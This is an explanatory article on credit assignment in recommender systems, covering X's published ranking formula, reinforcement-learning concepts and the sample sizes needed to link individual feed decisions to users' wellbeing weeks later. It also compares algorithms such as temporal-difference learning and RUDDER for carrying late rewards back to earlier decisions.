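# Credit assignment over long horizons in recommender systems: linking ranking decisions to wellbeing weeks later

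## How a recommender learns, and what delayed outcomes ask of it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a collection too large to browse. Recommender systems arrange social network feeds, the home pages of video and music services, and the listings of online shops. They learn from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. Nearly all of these records cover only the next few seconds or minutes, such as whether someone clicked, liked a post or watched a video to the end. Using the service may leave a person better or worse off over weeks or months, but the software almost never learns from these outcomes. To do so, it would have to work out how much each earlier decision contributed to the later outcome, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

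### One feed request

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens in the 2025 version when a user opens the For You timeline. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest selected by models of the user's interests. It removes posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score. It then adjusts the scores (by default, it multiplies the score of a reply from an unfollowed account by 0.5625), filters the posts again, and places the highest-scoring ones in the timeline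 among the advertisements.

A later release, which X (2026) updated in May, replaces the hand-designed inputs with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares as its input. The score keeps its form:

Final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them sinks.

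The weights strongly affect the ranking. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. If the model gives one post a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 20% of a like, those three actions contribute 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42 to its score. A second post, with chances of 4%, 1% and 5%, scores 0.575 and ranks higher, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply figure to 5.0. This changes the relative value of the reactions, but every term in the sum is still a prediction of what the user will do almost immediately. Even following the author, which affects the user's feed for months, is included only as the probability that the user will tap to follow.

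Like X, almost all of the industry trains recommenders on short-term measures, according to Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. This is practical because, if a recommendation counts as a success when a click follows at once, every impression yields a labelled example and engineers can use ordinary supervised learning. Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde (2020), in *From Clicks to Conversions*, point out that this approach depends on questionable assumptions and ignores later results such as sales or retention. Newer architectures don't necessarily change the target. *TGR* (2026) describes an industrial system that replaces the ranking stages one by one with generative models, each of which must match or beat its predecessor on the predecessor's own offline metrics.

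### One user over 60 days

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, has terms for what the usual score leaves out. An imagined user, Nadia, opens a video app every evening for 60 days. On day 1 the app places the first part of a beginners' running course third in her feed, and she watches it. It offers her more parts on days 4 and 9. By day 60 she runs twice a week, and that evening she fills in a short questionnaire about how her life has been going.

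The state is everything the system has on record about Nadia at a given moment: what she watched, what she skipped, the time of day, her device. It reflects her sleep or her job only where these affect her recorded behaviour. The policy is the rule that turns a state into a ranking decision. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens at each step, and they can define it however they like. It could be the minutes she watched that day, or 1 if she opened the app and 0 if she didn't. It could also be her questionnaire score, in which case the reward is zero for 59 days and equals the score on day 60.

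The return is the sum of the rewards from some step t onward, usually with later rewards weighted less:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + γ³Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Maystre and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as a user's fixed chance of leaving the service for good each day. The discounted sum then equals the total reward expected before the user leaves. The discount factor largely determines the horizon, the delay beyond which outcomes stop counting. With one step per day, a reward 60 days away keeps 55% of its weight if γ = 0.99 and 0.2% if γ = 0.9. Several earlier recommenders treated each recommendation as a step, and two that Maystre and colleagues cite used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. Nadia can scroll past ten videos in minutes, and at those values a reward ten recommendations away keeps 0.01% and 35% of its weight, respectively.

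The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the current policy from then on. The expected return is an average over all the ways the following weeks might go. Suppose the reward is minutes watched, with no discounting, and people in Nadia's state watch an average of 1,800 minutes over the 60 days. If placing the running video third on day 1 raises that average to 1,803, the placement's Q-value is 1,803. Its advantage is 3 minutes, the difference between its Q-value and the policy's average in the same state.

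Reinforcement learning is appealing here largely because of one result about Q-functions. If the true Q-values of the current policy are available, choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every state produces a policy at least as good as the current one from every starting point. Planning over 60 days then reduces to scoring candidates and putting the best one first, which the feed already does. The score would be a Q-value instead of a weighted sum of clicks and replies, and the main difficulty is estimating that Q-value.

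An A/B test divides users at random between two policies and compares the average outcome of the two groups. It can show whether a new policy as a whole left people watching more, or feeling better, after 60 days, but not which of the policy's thousands of choices caused the difference. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as blood pressure stands in for heart attacks in drug trials. If Nadia saves the running course to a list on day 1, the save might serve as a surrogate for her being a regular runner on day 60. A surrogate is safe to optimise only to the extent that the decision affects the late outcome through the surrogate. Saves may not meet this condition, because people who save running videos may have been about to take up running anyway.

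### Assigning the credit

The credit assignment problem is older than recommender systems, and entered artificial intelligence by 1961 in work on programs that played games such as chess and checkers. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw after a vast number of internal decisions, and the programmer has to find a way to divide the credit among them. Equal shares work only where the decisions contribute more or less independently. Researchers then favoured rewarding subgoals along the way, which is similar to using a surrogate. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the modern problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. That limit matters for recommenders because one person supplies very little experience of being better or worse off.

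*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives some sense of the proportions. It reports a six-month experiment with feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, run through a browser extension. Participants saw 196 million items, or about 20,900 for each of the 9,386 people in the analysis. That figure may be high, since 17,095 people installed the extension, and counting all of them gives about 11,500 each. However, the extension recorded only desktop browsing, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. By comparison, there were only three full surveys per person, at sign-up, in the autumn and in January, and many people skipped the last one.

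Nadia's 60 days would include thousands of ranking decisions and one questionnaire. Giving each decision an equal share of her score teaches the system nothing about the running video, because everything else she saw gets the same share. The system can learn about the video only by comparing her with similar people who saw something different. Maystre and colleagues name three obstacles: measurement, attribution and coordination.

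A system could randomise some of its recommendations and check whether the users who received a given item were doing better 60 days later. This estimate would be unbiased but very noisy, because people's behaviour varies enormously for reasons unrelated to the feed, and one recommendation is a tiny part of two months. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifelong health, and note that even the effects of large, lasting changes to recommendations are often lost in the noise of big A/B tests. In the invented example, if total viewing had a standard deviation of 900 minutes across users, a trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-minute advantage from a single placement of one video.

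Attribution would be difficult even without noise. Nadia's running habit may have come partly from the first video, from the reminders on days 4 and 9, or from a music clip on day 1 that put her in the mood to try something new. The contributions also depend on each other. Showing her part one helps a lot if the app later offers part two and very little if it doesn't, so the value of a decision today depends on the policy that will be running next week. Chagniot and colleagues contrast this with a medical trial, in which each group receives a treatment or a placebo and the researchers then wait. A recommender keeps intervening at irregular times, so the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Online advertising has long used a rule of thumb called last-click attribution, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Chagniot and colleagues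 object that this rewards clicks that tend to come before purchases, whether or not they cause them.

Coordination is as much an organisational problem as a mathematical one. A large service has separate teams for the home page, search, and playlists or notifications, and each tunes its own part for an immediate result, but a person may use all of these parts over the 60 days. Suppose the home page introduces Nadia to the running course because search is expected to show it to her again. A change by the search team can destroy the value of that recommendation, and the loss may not show up in either team's metrics. Maystre and colleagues keep the problem manageable by defining the Q-function for a single slot in the app and holding everything else, now and later, at the current policy. The resulting estimate is valid only while the rest of the app stays roughly the same.

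### A faithful reward and a model of consequences

All three difficulties concern how decisions lead to outcomes. They would remain even if the outcome were easy to record, such as whether Nadia still has a subscription. Choosing an outcome worth optimising is a separate problem, though work on long-term recommendation often conflates the two.

To learn from wellbeing, a recommender needs a reward that accurately measures wellbeing at the right horizon, and a model of how its decisions produce outcomes. "Model" here is meant broadly and includes both a bare Q-function and a full simulation of the user. A system can have either the reward or the model without the other. If the video app had a perfect model but its reward was minutes watched, it would become very good at making Nadia watch, regardless of the effect on her. With a perfect measure of her wellbeing on day 60 but no model, its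 designers could know that she was doing well but not which of several thousand decisions to repeat. The horizon is part of the reward because a measurement can be accurate but taken at the wrong time. For example, how amused Nadia felt on closing the app one evening doesn't measure her wellbeing weeks later.

Most long-horizon work so far has used retention or time spent as its reward. Maystre and colleagues' examples of a 60-day outcome are whether the user still subscribes and how many minutes the user listened. Such measures are attractive because the service already logs them for every user every day, and because they affect its income. They also carry some information about wellbeing, since people abandon services that bore or upset them. But a reward based on retention would count it as a success if Nadia came back every night because she couldn't sleep, and as a failure if she cancelled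 in week seven because she was out running.

Immediate engagement is also a flawed signal because people may engage with posts they disagree with. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared 715 X users' answers to a personal values survey with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to boost posts into the For You feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they matched them. The researchers attributed this to people's readiness to engage with things they disagree with. Li and Gao, however, count replies among the thoughtful responses that a platform should look for. Each account may fit some replies, but the log entry is much the same either way. Summing these entries over 60 days lengthens the horizon but doesn't show which replies were thoughtful. The study shows a gap between what people engage with and what they endorse.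 Personal values aren't the same as wellbeing, though, so it leaves open how either engagement or endorsement relates to how people feel two months later.

Measuring wellbeing requires asking people about it. Stray and colleagues used the WHO-5, a standard scale that asks how often someone has felt cheerful, calm or active, woken up rested, and found daily life full of interesting things. Their altered feeds reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and increased it on X by 0.32, but had no detectable effect on wellbeing scores. Because these shifts in use were so small, the result doesn't rule out an effect from larger ones. Still, a system rewarded for time spent would have recorded a loss on Facebook and a gain on X, while the trial detected neither in wellbeing. Participants did report a difference on a separate index of their recent experiences on the three platforms, which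 fell by 0.038 of a standard deviation, the usual spread of scores across people.

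## Theory: why a long, noisy horizon weakens the learning signal

To learn from wellbeing, a recommender would have to evaluate individual decisions, whereas Stray and colleagues evaluated only whole policies in their trial. As the number of decisions grows, each one accounts for less of the outcome, but the outcome stays just as noisy.

### One decision among 3,000

Suppose a service has an old policy and a new one, and either would make 3,000 ranking decisions for each user over 60 days. Switching a user to the new one raises wellbeing by 0.06 SD, about the size of effect that trials have found weeks after a change to the feed. If the decisions matter equally and their effects add up, each one contributes 0.06 / 3,000 = 0.00002 SD.

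In an A/B test with N people in two equal groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the outcome's SD (here 1, since the effects are already in SDs). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of spotting a real effect, which they call 80% power. The effect must then be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power. Solving for N gives

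N = 4 × 2.8² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 31.4 σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the effect. For the whole policy, Δ is 0.06 and the trial needs about 8,700 people. For a single decision, Δ is 0.00002 and the trial needs about 78 billion, more than nine times the number of people alive. Dividing the effect among K decisions makes it K times smaller, and because the formula squares the effect, the number of people grows by K², or 9 million.

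Randomizing each decision separately gives a weak signal about wellbeing, because users hardly differ in how many of the new policy's choices they get. A service could flip a coin at every decision, for every user, to choose between the old policy's item and the new policy's. An analyst would then check whether people who happened to get more of the new policy's choices ended up better off. Over 3,000 decisions, nearly everyone gets close to 1,500 of the new policy's choices, with a standard deviation of about 27, and a difference of 27 decisions changes wellbeing by less than 0.0006 SD.

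One formula covers all three designs:

N ≈ 7.85 σ² / (δ² × V)

Here δ is the effect of one decision, and V is the variance across people in the number of new choices they receive. V is K²/4 if each person gets the new policy for all K decisions or for none, K/4 if a separate coin flip sets the policy for each decision, and 1/4 if only one decision varies.

| What the service randomises | Spread (SD) in new choices per person | People needed | Ratio to the first row |
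| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole policy | 1,500 | 8,700 | 1 |
| Every decision, independently | 27 | 26 million | K = 3,000 |
| One decision only | 0.5 | 78 billion | K² = 9 million |

The 26 million figure is more optimistic than it looks, because a sample of that size estimates only the average effect of a new-style choice, and the example assumes that every choice has the same effect. If some choices help and others do nothing, finding the effect of each still takes about 78 billion people, although a single experiment of that size would measure all 3,000 at once. Unequal effects can also make things easier. If 30 decisions produced the whole 0.06 SD, each would contribute 0.002 SD, and testing one of them would take about 7.8 million people. The analysts would have to know which one to test, or use between three and four times as many people to search among all 3,000.

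Even the first row is hard to achieve. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 responses to their last survey. By the same formula, that many responses split into two equal groups would reliably reveal only effects of about 0.09 SD or more. Their analysis could detect smaller effects because it used each person's earlier answers. If earlier answers predict half of the variance in later ones, using them halves every number in the table but doesn't change the ratios. Nonresponse further increases the number of people who must be surveyed. If one user in 20 answers, getting 26 million answers requires asking 520 million people.

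Narrowing the outcome removes much more noise. Maystre and colleagues predicted a user's future listening to the recommended show instead of all future listening, which reduced the data needed by up to a factor of 120,000 in illustrative experiments. Reusing old logs takes fewer resources than running new trials. The usual correction gives more weight to users whose histories resemble what the new policy would have done, but these weights become extremely uneven over thousands of decisions.

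### One score for a whole sequence

Growth like the K² in the table also appears outside simple trials. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) studied an algorithm that learns from logs in which each complete sequence of states and actions is labeled only with a noisy measurement of its total reward. The algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² sequences to get within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For logs that show the reward at every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε².

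Those figures assume that the total reward can grow with H. A wellbeing scale has a fixed maximum, so a fairer comparison rescales the total to at most 1. The two expressions then become H²/ε² and H/ε², and the first grows with the square of the number of decisions, as in the worked example. Ren and Xie's hard case is also close to that example. It is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, and the logs cover the best policy's actions well. The extra factor of H therefore comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number.

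Learning is easier if the effects of separate decisions add up. Suppose instead that a habit forms only if the app shows five particular videos. If independent coin flips decide whether to show each video, one user in 32 sees all five on average, and the other 31 provide almost no evidence that the set is worth anything. Ren and Xie also analyse the extreme case, in which the outcome is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The number of sequences needed then grows as 2 to the power H. With 30 steps, their bound implies that a learner needs more than 268 million sequences to get its expected shortfall below one eighth.

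Active experimentation doesn't remove the problem either. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that chooses its own actions and sees only the final total. When the total is at most 1, about H³/ε² sequences are enough, multiplied by terms for how varied the environment is and how complex the learner's functions are. This polynomial growth is encouraging in theory, but H³ is 27 billion when H is 3,000. They also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from the final total takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features that determine the reward. When the rewards at both steps are visible, known algorithms need a number proportional to the square of the number of features.

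These results apply to particular classes of problem, so the ratios K and K² aren't general laws. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in training language models, makes this point about methods that adjust a policy directly. When every decision gets the same final score, the resulting noise also depends on how the decisions vary together and on what baseline the learner subtracts, so no multiplier based on the horizon alone fits every case.

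### What discounting leaves out

Discounting leaves a learner with fewer decisions to disentangle by giving less weight to later rewards, but it can make rewards weeks away negligible. The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. This horizon is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 4 at 0.75, 8 at 0.875 and 100 at 0.99. At 50 decisions a day, 100 steps is two days of Nadia's feed. With γ = 0.99, a reward 3,000 decisions away has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. An effective horizon of 3,000 decisions would require a γ of about 0.9997.

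The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines discounting bias as the systematic tendency, caused by discounting, to favour short-term over long-term rewards. In a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), an agent chooses between 10 points now and 200 points four steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, the 200 points are worth 5.12 now, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 12.5, so it waits.

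Their second example is closer to a worry people have about feeds. One branch gives an immediate reward of 10, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. An agent with γ = 0.2 chooses the first branch. With γ from 0.3 to 0.7, it chooses the second, because it counts more of the gain than of the loss that follows. At 0.8 and above, it chooses the first again. Lengthening the horizon only partway can therefore lead to a worse choice than leaving it short.

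Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that discounting does no harm if the only reward comes at the end and always at the same step. Every policy's return shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. A feed rewarded only by a wellbeing survey does not meet the second condition if each step is a ranking decision, because people scroll different amounts. Suppose one user sees 2,000 items before the day-60 survey and another sees 4,000, and both give the same positive score. With γ = 0.99, the first score counts about 500 million times as much as the second, so training would favour anything that made people scroll less before the survey, regardless of how they felt.

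Using days as steps avoids this, since the survey then always comes 60 steps later. But each action is then a whole day's feed, and the learner still has to divide the credit among its 50 decisions. Adding minutes watched to the reward brings back the original bias at the decision level, because with the survey weighted at 10⁻¹³, no plausible gain in its score could outweigh one extra minute watched tonight.

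Engineers accept the bias because discounting reduces noise. According to *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019), optimising the undiscounted sum directly gives estimates too variable to use, so researchers train modern algorithms with γ below 1 and evaluate them on undiscounted rewards. If each step's reward carries independent noise of the same size, the noise in an undiscounted sum over 3,000 steps is about 55 times that of one step, compared with about 7 times when γ = 0.99. In one of Samiei and colleagues' grid-world tasks, an agent had 5,000 steps to collect 40 scattered rewards, and it learned best with effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps, even though its score counted every reward equally.

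That benefit depends on rewards arriving along the way. If the only reward comes from a survey at the end, discounting scales the signal and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. For tasks of known length, the thesis recommends setting a fixed end date and dropping the discount factor. This removes the bias, but the learner still needs the sample sizes in the table.

### The cost of waiting

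A 60-day outcome also limits how often a service can learn. If engineers wait for the outcome of each policy change before choosing the next, they can complete about six cycles a year, compared with 365 for a service that retrains every day on the previous day's clicks. Enrolling a new group of users every day eventually produces results every day, but each result is for a policy that the service adopted 60 days earlier.

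Sixty days may be too short to measure the full effect of a ranking change. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which users took about three months to respond fully to changes in a platform, which is partly why they believe their own six-month trial measured settled effects. However, waiting three months would cut the number of cycles to four a year.

While the service waits for an outcome, the posts it is learning about disappear. X's 2025 ranking code drops posts older than 48 hours, so a post has been out of circulation for 58 days by the time the first 60-day outcome arrives. The service has to assign credit to something that lasts longer, such as a topic or a type of post, and assume that later posts of that type will have the same effect. The ranking policy changes too. X updated its published ranking code in May 2026 and published different weights in August, leaving time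 for only one or at most two complete 60-day cycles. Each change partly invalidates the Q-values that the service is still estimating.

Pooling data across cycles would reduce noise if nothing changed between them. But a service that could collect a million survey answers per cycle would need 26 cycles, or more than four years, to reach the table's middle row, and few feeds or users stay the same for that long.

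### Holding an action for longer

The most direct response to tiny advantages is to make them bigger. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) observe that recommendations can influence a user's underlying state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. They cite two earlier experiments, one on advertising at Google and one on more varied recommendations at YouTube, in which users' behaviour changed slowly over months. Over such a long period, differences in immediate reward easily swamp the long-term effect of any single recommendation.

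Their illustrative model has two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but wears the user's satisfaction down, and "Kale" is less appealing but builds it up. The recommender can't see satisfaction and has to infer it from behaviour. A running total p records past exposure, and each recommendation updates it:

p ← βp + 1 after Kale, and p ← βp − 1 after Choc

The number β, between 0 and 1, makes old exposure fade. Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of the total p, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp)), where τ sets how sharply it responds. Average engagement is s multiplied by a constant for the item, which in the experiments is 8 for Choc and 2 for Kale, so at any given moment Choc gets four times the engagement Kale would. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.25, as in the experiments, a user who gets only Choc ends up with a satisfaction of about 0.08 and an engagement of 0.6 per step. A user who gets only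 Kale ends up with a satisfaction of 0.92 and an engagement of 1.85. The best policy offers Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc when it is high. The reward is engagement, so satisfaction with the service counts only through its effect on use, and the model leaves out the user's wider wellbeing.

The Q-values of the two items are close at every level of satisfaction. If the learner can be wrong about each Q-value by up to δ, it may pick the wrong item whenever the true values differ by less than 2δ. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the learner's reading of satisfaction, the estimated values became practically indistinguishable at all but the highest levels. More data wouldn't have fixed this, because the errors came from misjudging the user's state.

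The proposed remedy is to make the recommender repeat its choice for k steps. If Kale is better than Choc now and will stay better for the next few steps, choosing Choc k times in a row is a much bigger mistake than choosing it once. If Kale's advantage stays constant, the gap between the two options grows by a factor of (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is 4.9 for k = 5 and γ = 0.99. The learner still makes only one judgement, at the start of the run, so the gap can become larger than the error in that judgement.

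The same idea reduces the sample sizes above. If the service flips the coin once a day instead of once per decision, all 50 of a day's decisions use the same policy. People then differ more in how much of the new policy they get, and the required sample size falls from 26 million to about 520,000. A weekly coin flip lowers it to about 75,000. However, the service learns only whether a day or a week of the new policy is better, and nothing about the individual decisions within that period. In a real feed, holding an action would presumably mean keeping a setting fixed, such as the share of long videos, rather than showing the same clip repeatedly.

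Holding an action also makes the policy react late. Mladenov and colleagues prove that the best policy restricted to runs of k steps loses at most 2kL/(1 − γ) compared with the best unrestricted one, where L is the most that an action's value can change from one step to the next. They also prove a lower bound on the enlarged advantage, but it is useful only in environments that change very slowly. With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, it guarantees an improvement only if the original advantage is at least 264 times L. With an effective horizon of 3,000 steps, the figure rises to about 7,500. These are worst cases, and actual gains can be much larger, but the guarantee weakens on long horizons, where it would be most useful for a recommender.

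In simulations of the Choc and Kale model, the authors trained ten policies for each setting and tested repeating each action for three or five steps. Repetition improved performance by a factor of almost two at γ = 0.99. They also tried a more flexible method that lets the recommender switch at any time but penalizes each switch, so it keeps its current action until the expected gain from switching exceeds the penalty. This method could respond to sudden events, but its gains were smaller, and too high a penalty did worse than none. The authors suspect that fixed runs also benefited from training data generated by policies that repeated their actions. The experiment involved no real users, and the model's designers made satisfaction change slowly, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how slowly real users' satisfaction changes.

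### Whether the horizon itself is to blame

Some theorists would object that the length of the horizon isn't the real obstacle. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved that, in their setting, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon H. This disproved a 2018 conjecture by Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal that the number must grow at least in proportion to H, even when the total reward per episode is at most 1. Going from 60 steps to 3,000 roughly doubles the logarithm. Episodes are the right thing to count for feeds because each one corresponds to one user's 60 days, and users who answer surveys are scarce.

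In the proof, Wang and colleagues first build a list of policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one for any environment with the given numbers of states and actions. The list is enormous, but the amount of data needed to search it depends on the logarithm of its length. They then reuse data across policies. If one policy has already tried an action in some state, the recorded result can replace a new trial for another policy that would take the same action there. A longer episode contains more of these records, which makes up for having more steps to plan.

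The first row of the table shows a simple version of this. The number of people needed to compare two whole policies, 8,700, depends on the total effect of 0.06 SD, not on K. If a service had only a few policies to choose from, it could test each one and ignore the number of decisions inside it. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, later removed even the logarithmic dependence on the horizon. Their method needs about S⁹A³/ε² episodes for S states and A actions.

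Feeds satisfy the assumption about total reward. A questionnaire score has a minimum and a maximum, so it can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the proofs allow all of the reward to arrive in a single step.

The guarantee's dependence on the number of states is harder to accept. If a feed had only 1,000 distinguishable user states, S⁹ alone would be 10²⁷. A learner might need far fewer episodes than this guarantee requires, but in an environment with no exploitable structure it still needs at least some multiple of SA/ε². With 1,000 states, X's 1,700 candidate posts as the actions, and a target of ε = 0.01, SA/ε² is 17 billion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real state spaces can be huge. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by replacing the count of states with measures of how complicated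 the learner's model of the environment is, and its method needs less data when returns vary little. It assumes that the learner already knows the reward for every state and action, and that the true model of user behaviour is among the candidate models. Neither is true of wellbeing, and the returns of a wellbeing policy vary a great deal.

In the 2020 proof, the algorithm also receives a reward after each action, and that reward depends only on the current state and action. A day-60 survey would fit this setup if the state on day 60 included how the person was doing. Click logs don't include this, so the survey score depends on the whole history, as in Ren and Xie's setting. The two results are consistent because each step in Ren and Xie's chain is a separate state, so a requirement that grows with the number of states also grows with the horizon.

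The horizon-free proofs also require an environment whose rules stay the same from step to step. Zhang and colleagues note that if the rules can differ at each step, the learner's cumulative loss must grow by a factor of √H, which corresponds to H times as many episodes. For 3,000 decisions, this is the same factor of 3,000 that separates the first two rows of the table. A feed with new posts every hour and a constantly revised ranking model is somewhere between these two extremes. How far it is from a fixed environment is an empirical question that none of these proofs address.

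Finally, the learner has to be able to observe the state. Two users with the same click history may differ in an important way. One may be lonely, for example, and the other only bored. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) studies environments in which each episode has a hidden type of this sort. Without extra conditions, earlier algorithms could need a number of samples that grows as Aᴴ, where A is the number of possible actions and H is the number of steps. With one choice between two actions each day for 60 days, Aᴴ is about 10¹⁸. The paper aims to replace the horizon in the exponent with the number of hidden types. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gets an almost horizon-free result, provided that the learner finds out each user's type after the episode. A good questionnaire on day 60 might reveal some of this information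 for the users who fill it in.

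## Benchmark evidence: algorithms that carry late rewards back to early decisions

Theory gives lower bounds on the data a learner needs. Practical algorithms often need far more, and they differ in how they credit a late reward to the earlier decision that caused it. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, mostly games and simulated tasks where they know the true cause of each reward.

### Ten recommendations and one cause

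Suppose an app shows a user ten items in a row and flips a coin each time to choose between a running video and a music clip. The reward comes after the tenth item and is 1 if the second item was a running video and 0 if it was a music clip. At the second step, the running video therefore has an advantage of +0.5 and the music clip has an advantage of −0.5. The other nine choices don't affect the reward, so their advantages are zero.

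This small example contains the main difficulties that Pignatelli and colleagues discuss in their survey. The reward comes eight steps after its cause, and nine of the ten actions have no influence on it. Many routes also lead to the reward (called transpositions in the survey). Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 512 earn it, so you can't tell from one rewarded sequence which of its items mattered. They add that researchers still lack an agreed mathematical definition of credit. Most algorithms use Q-values, while others measure an action's influence differently.

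A noisy version is closer to real life. Suppose a running video in second place raises the chance of the reward only from 50% to 51%. A trial would then need about 78,500 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Whole returns and running estimates

Monte Carlo methods wait until the end and credit each action with all the reward that followed it. If a user's final reward is 1, all ten actions get a credit of 1, so the learner has to average over many users to find which action mattered. Users who got the running video second average 1 and those who got the clip average 0, while at each of the other nine steps the average is about 0.5 whichever option the user got. The learner estimates only these averages, and the estimates are unbiased. But each average includes all the variation in the final reward, so in the noisy version the learner needs as many users as the trial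 does.

REINFORCE, the basic method for adjusting a policy directly, uses the same returns and makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Subtracting the average return of 0.5 reduces the noise, but the nine irrelevant actions still get a push of +0.5 after every success and −0.5 after every failure, and these pushes cancel out only over many users.

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the return expected from each situation s, and after every step it moves that estimate towards the estimate for the next situation, s′:

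V(s) ← V(s) + α × [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose α is 0.1, there is no discounting, all estimates start at zero, and each situation records which item came second. The first rewarded user changes only the estimate just before the reward. The second also changes the estimate one step earlier, and so on. The estimate for the situation after the second item first changes with the eighth rewarded user, when it rises by one hundred-millionth. It needs about 77 rewarded users to get halfway to its true value, compared with seven for a Monte Carlo estimate with the same learning rate. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct errors in these estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

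Temporal-difference learning reduces variance because each update depends on two neighbouring estimates instead of the whole noisy future. It also introduces bias, because errors in one estimate spread to the others. The bias is especially serious when the record is incomplete. If the app's log no longer shows, from the third item on, which item came second, all users share a single estimate of 0.5 at that point. Both choices at the second step then look equally good, however many users the app observes. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues warn in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that such bias can be permanent. A feed runs this risk because its click logs are incomplete. Monte Carlo learning avoids it by comparing the second choice directly with the final reward.

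Multi-step methods pass each temporal-difference error back over many steps at once, multiplying it by γλ per step, where λ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, λ = 0 gives the one-step method, λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo, and values in between are a compromise. With λ = 0.8 and untrained estimates, the first reward gives the tenth item a credit of 1 and the second item, the real cause, only 0.17. With the same λ, an action 100 decisions back, or two days of Nadia's feed, gets 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At first, the method gives the most credit to recent actions, whether or not they caused the reward. Better estimates eventually correct this.

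### Crediting changes in a forecast

RUDDER assigns credit by forecasting the final return instead of favoring recent actions. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory, learns from completed sequences to predict this return at every step. Each step then receives a new reward equal to the change in the prediction. In the example, a trained network predicts 0.5 after the first item, whichever it is, and 1 if a running video comes second. The first two steps then get 0.5 each, and the other eight get 0. If a clip comes second instead, the second step gets −0.5 and the total is 0. Because the new rewards aren't delayed, a learner can judge each action by its immediate reward.

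Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward between steps without changing any sequence's total leaves the best policy the same. If the network's final prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds the difference at the end of the sequence to keep the total correct. The ideal redistribution gives each step the difference between consecutive Q-values, which the network has to learn.

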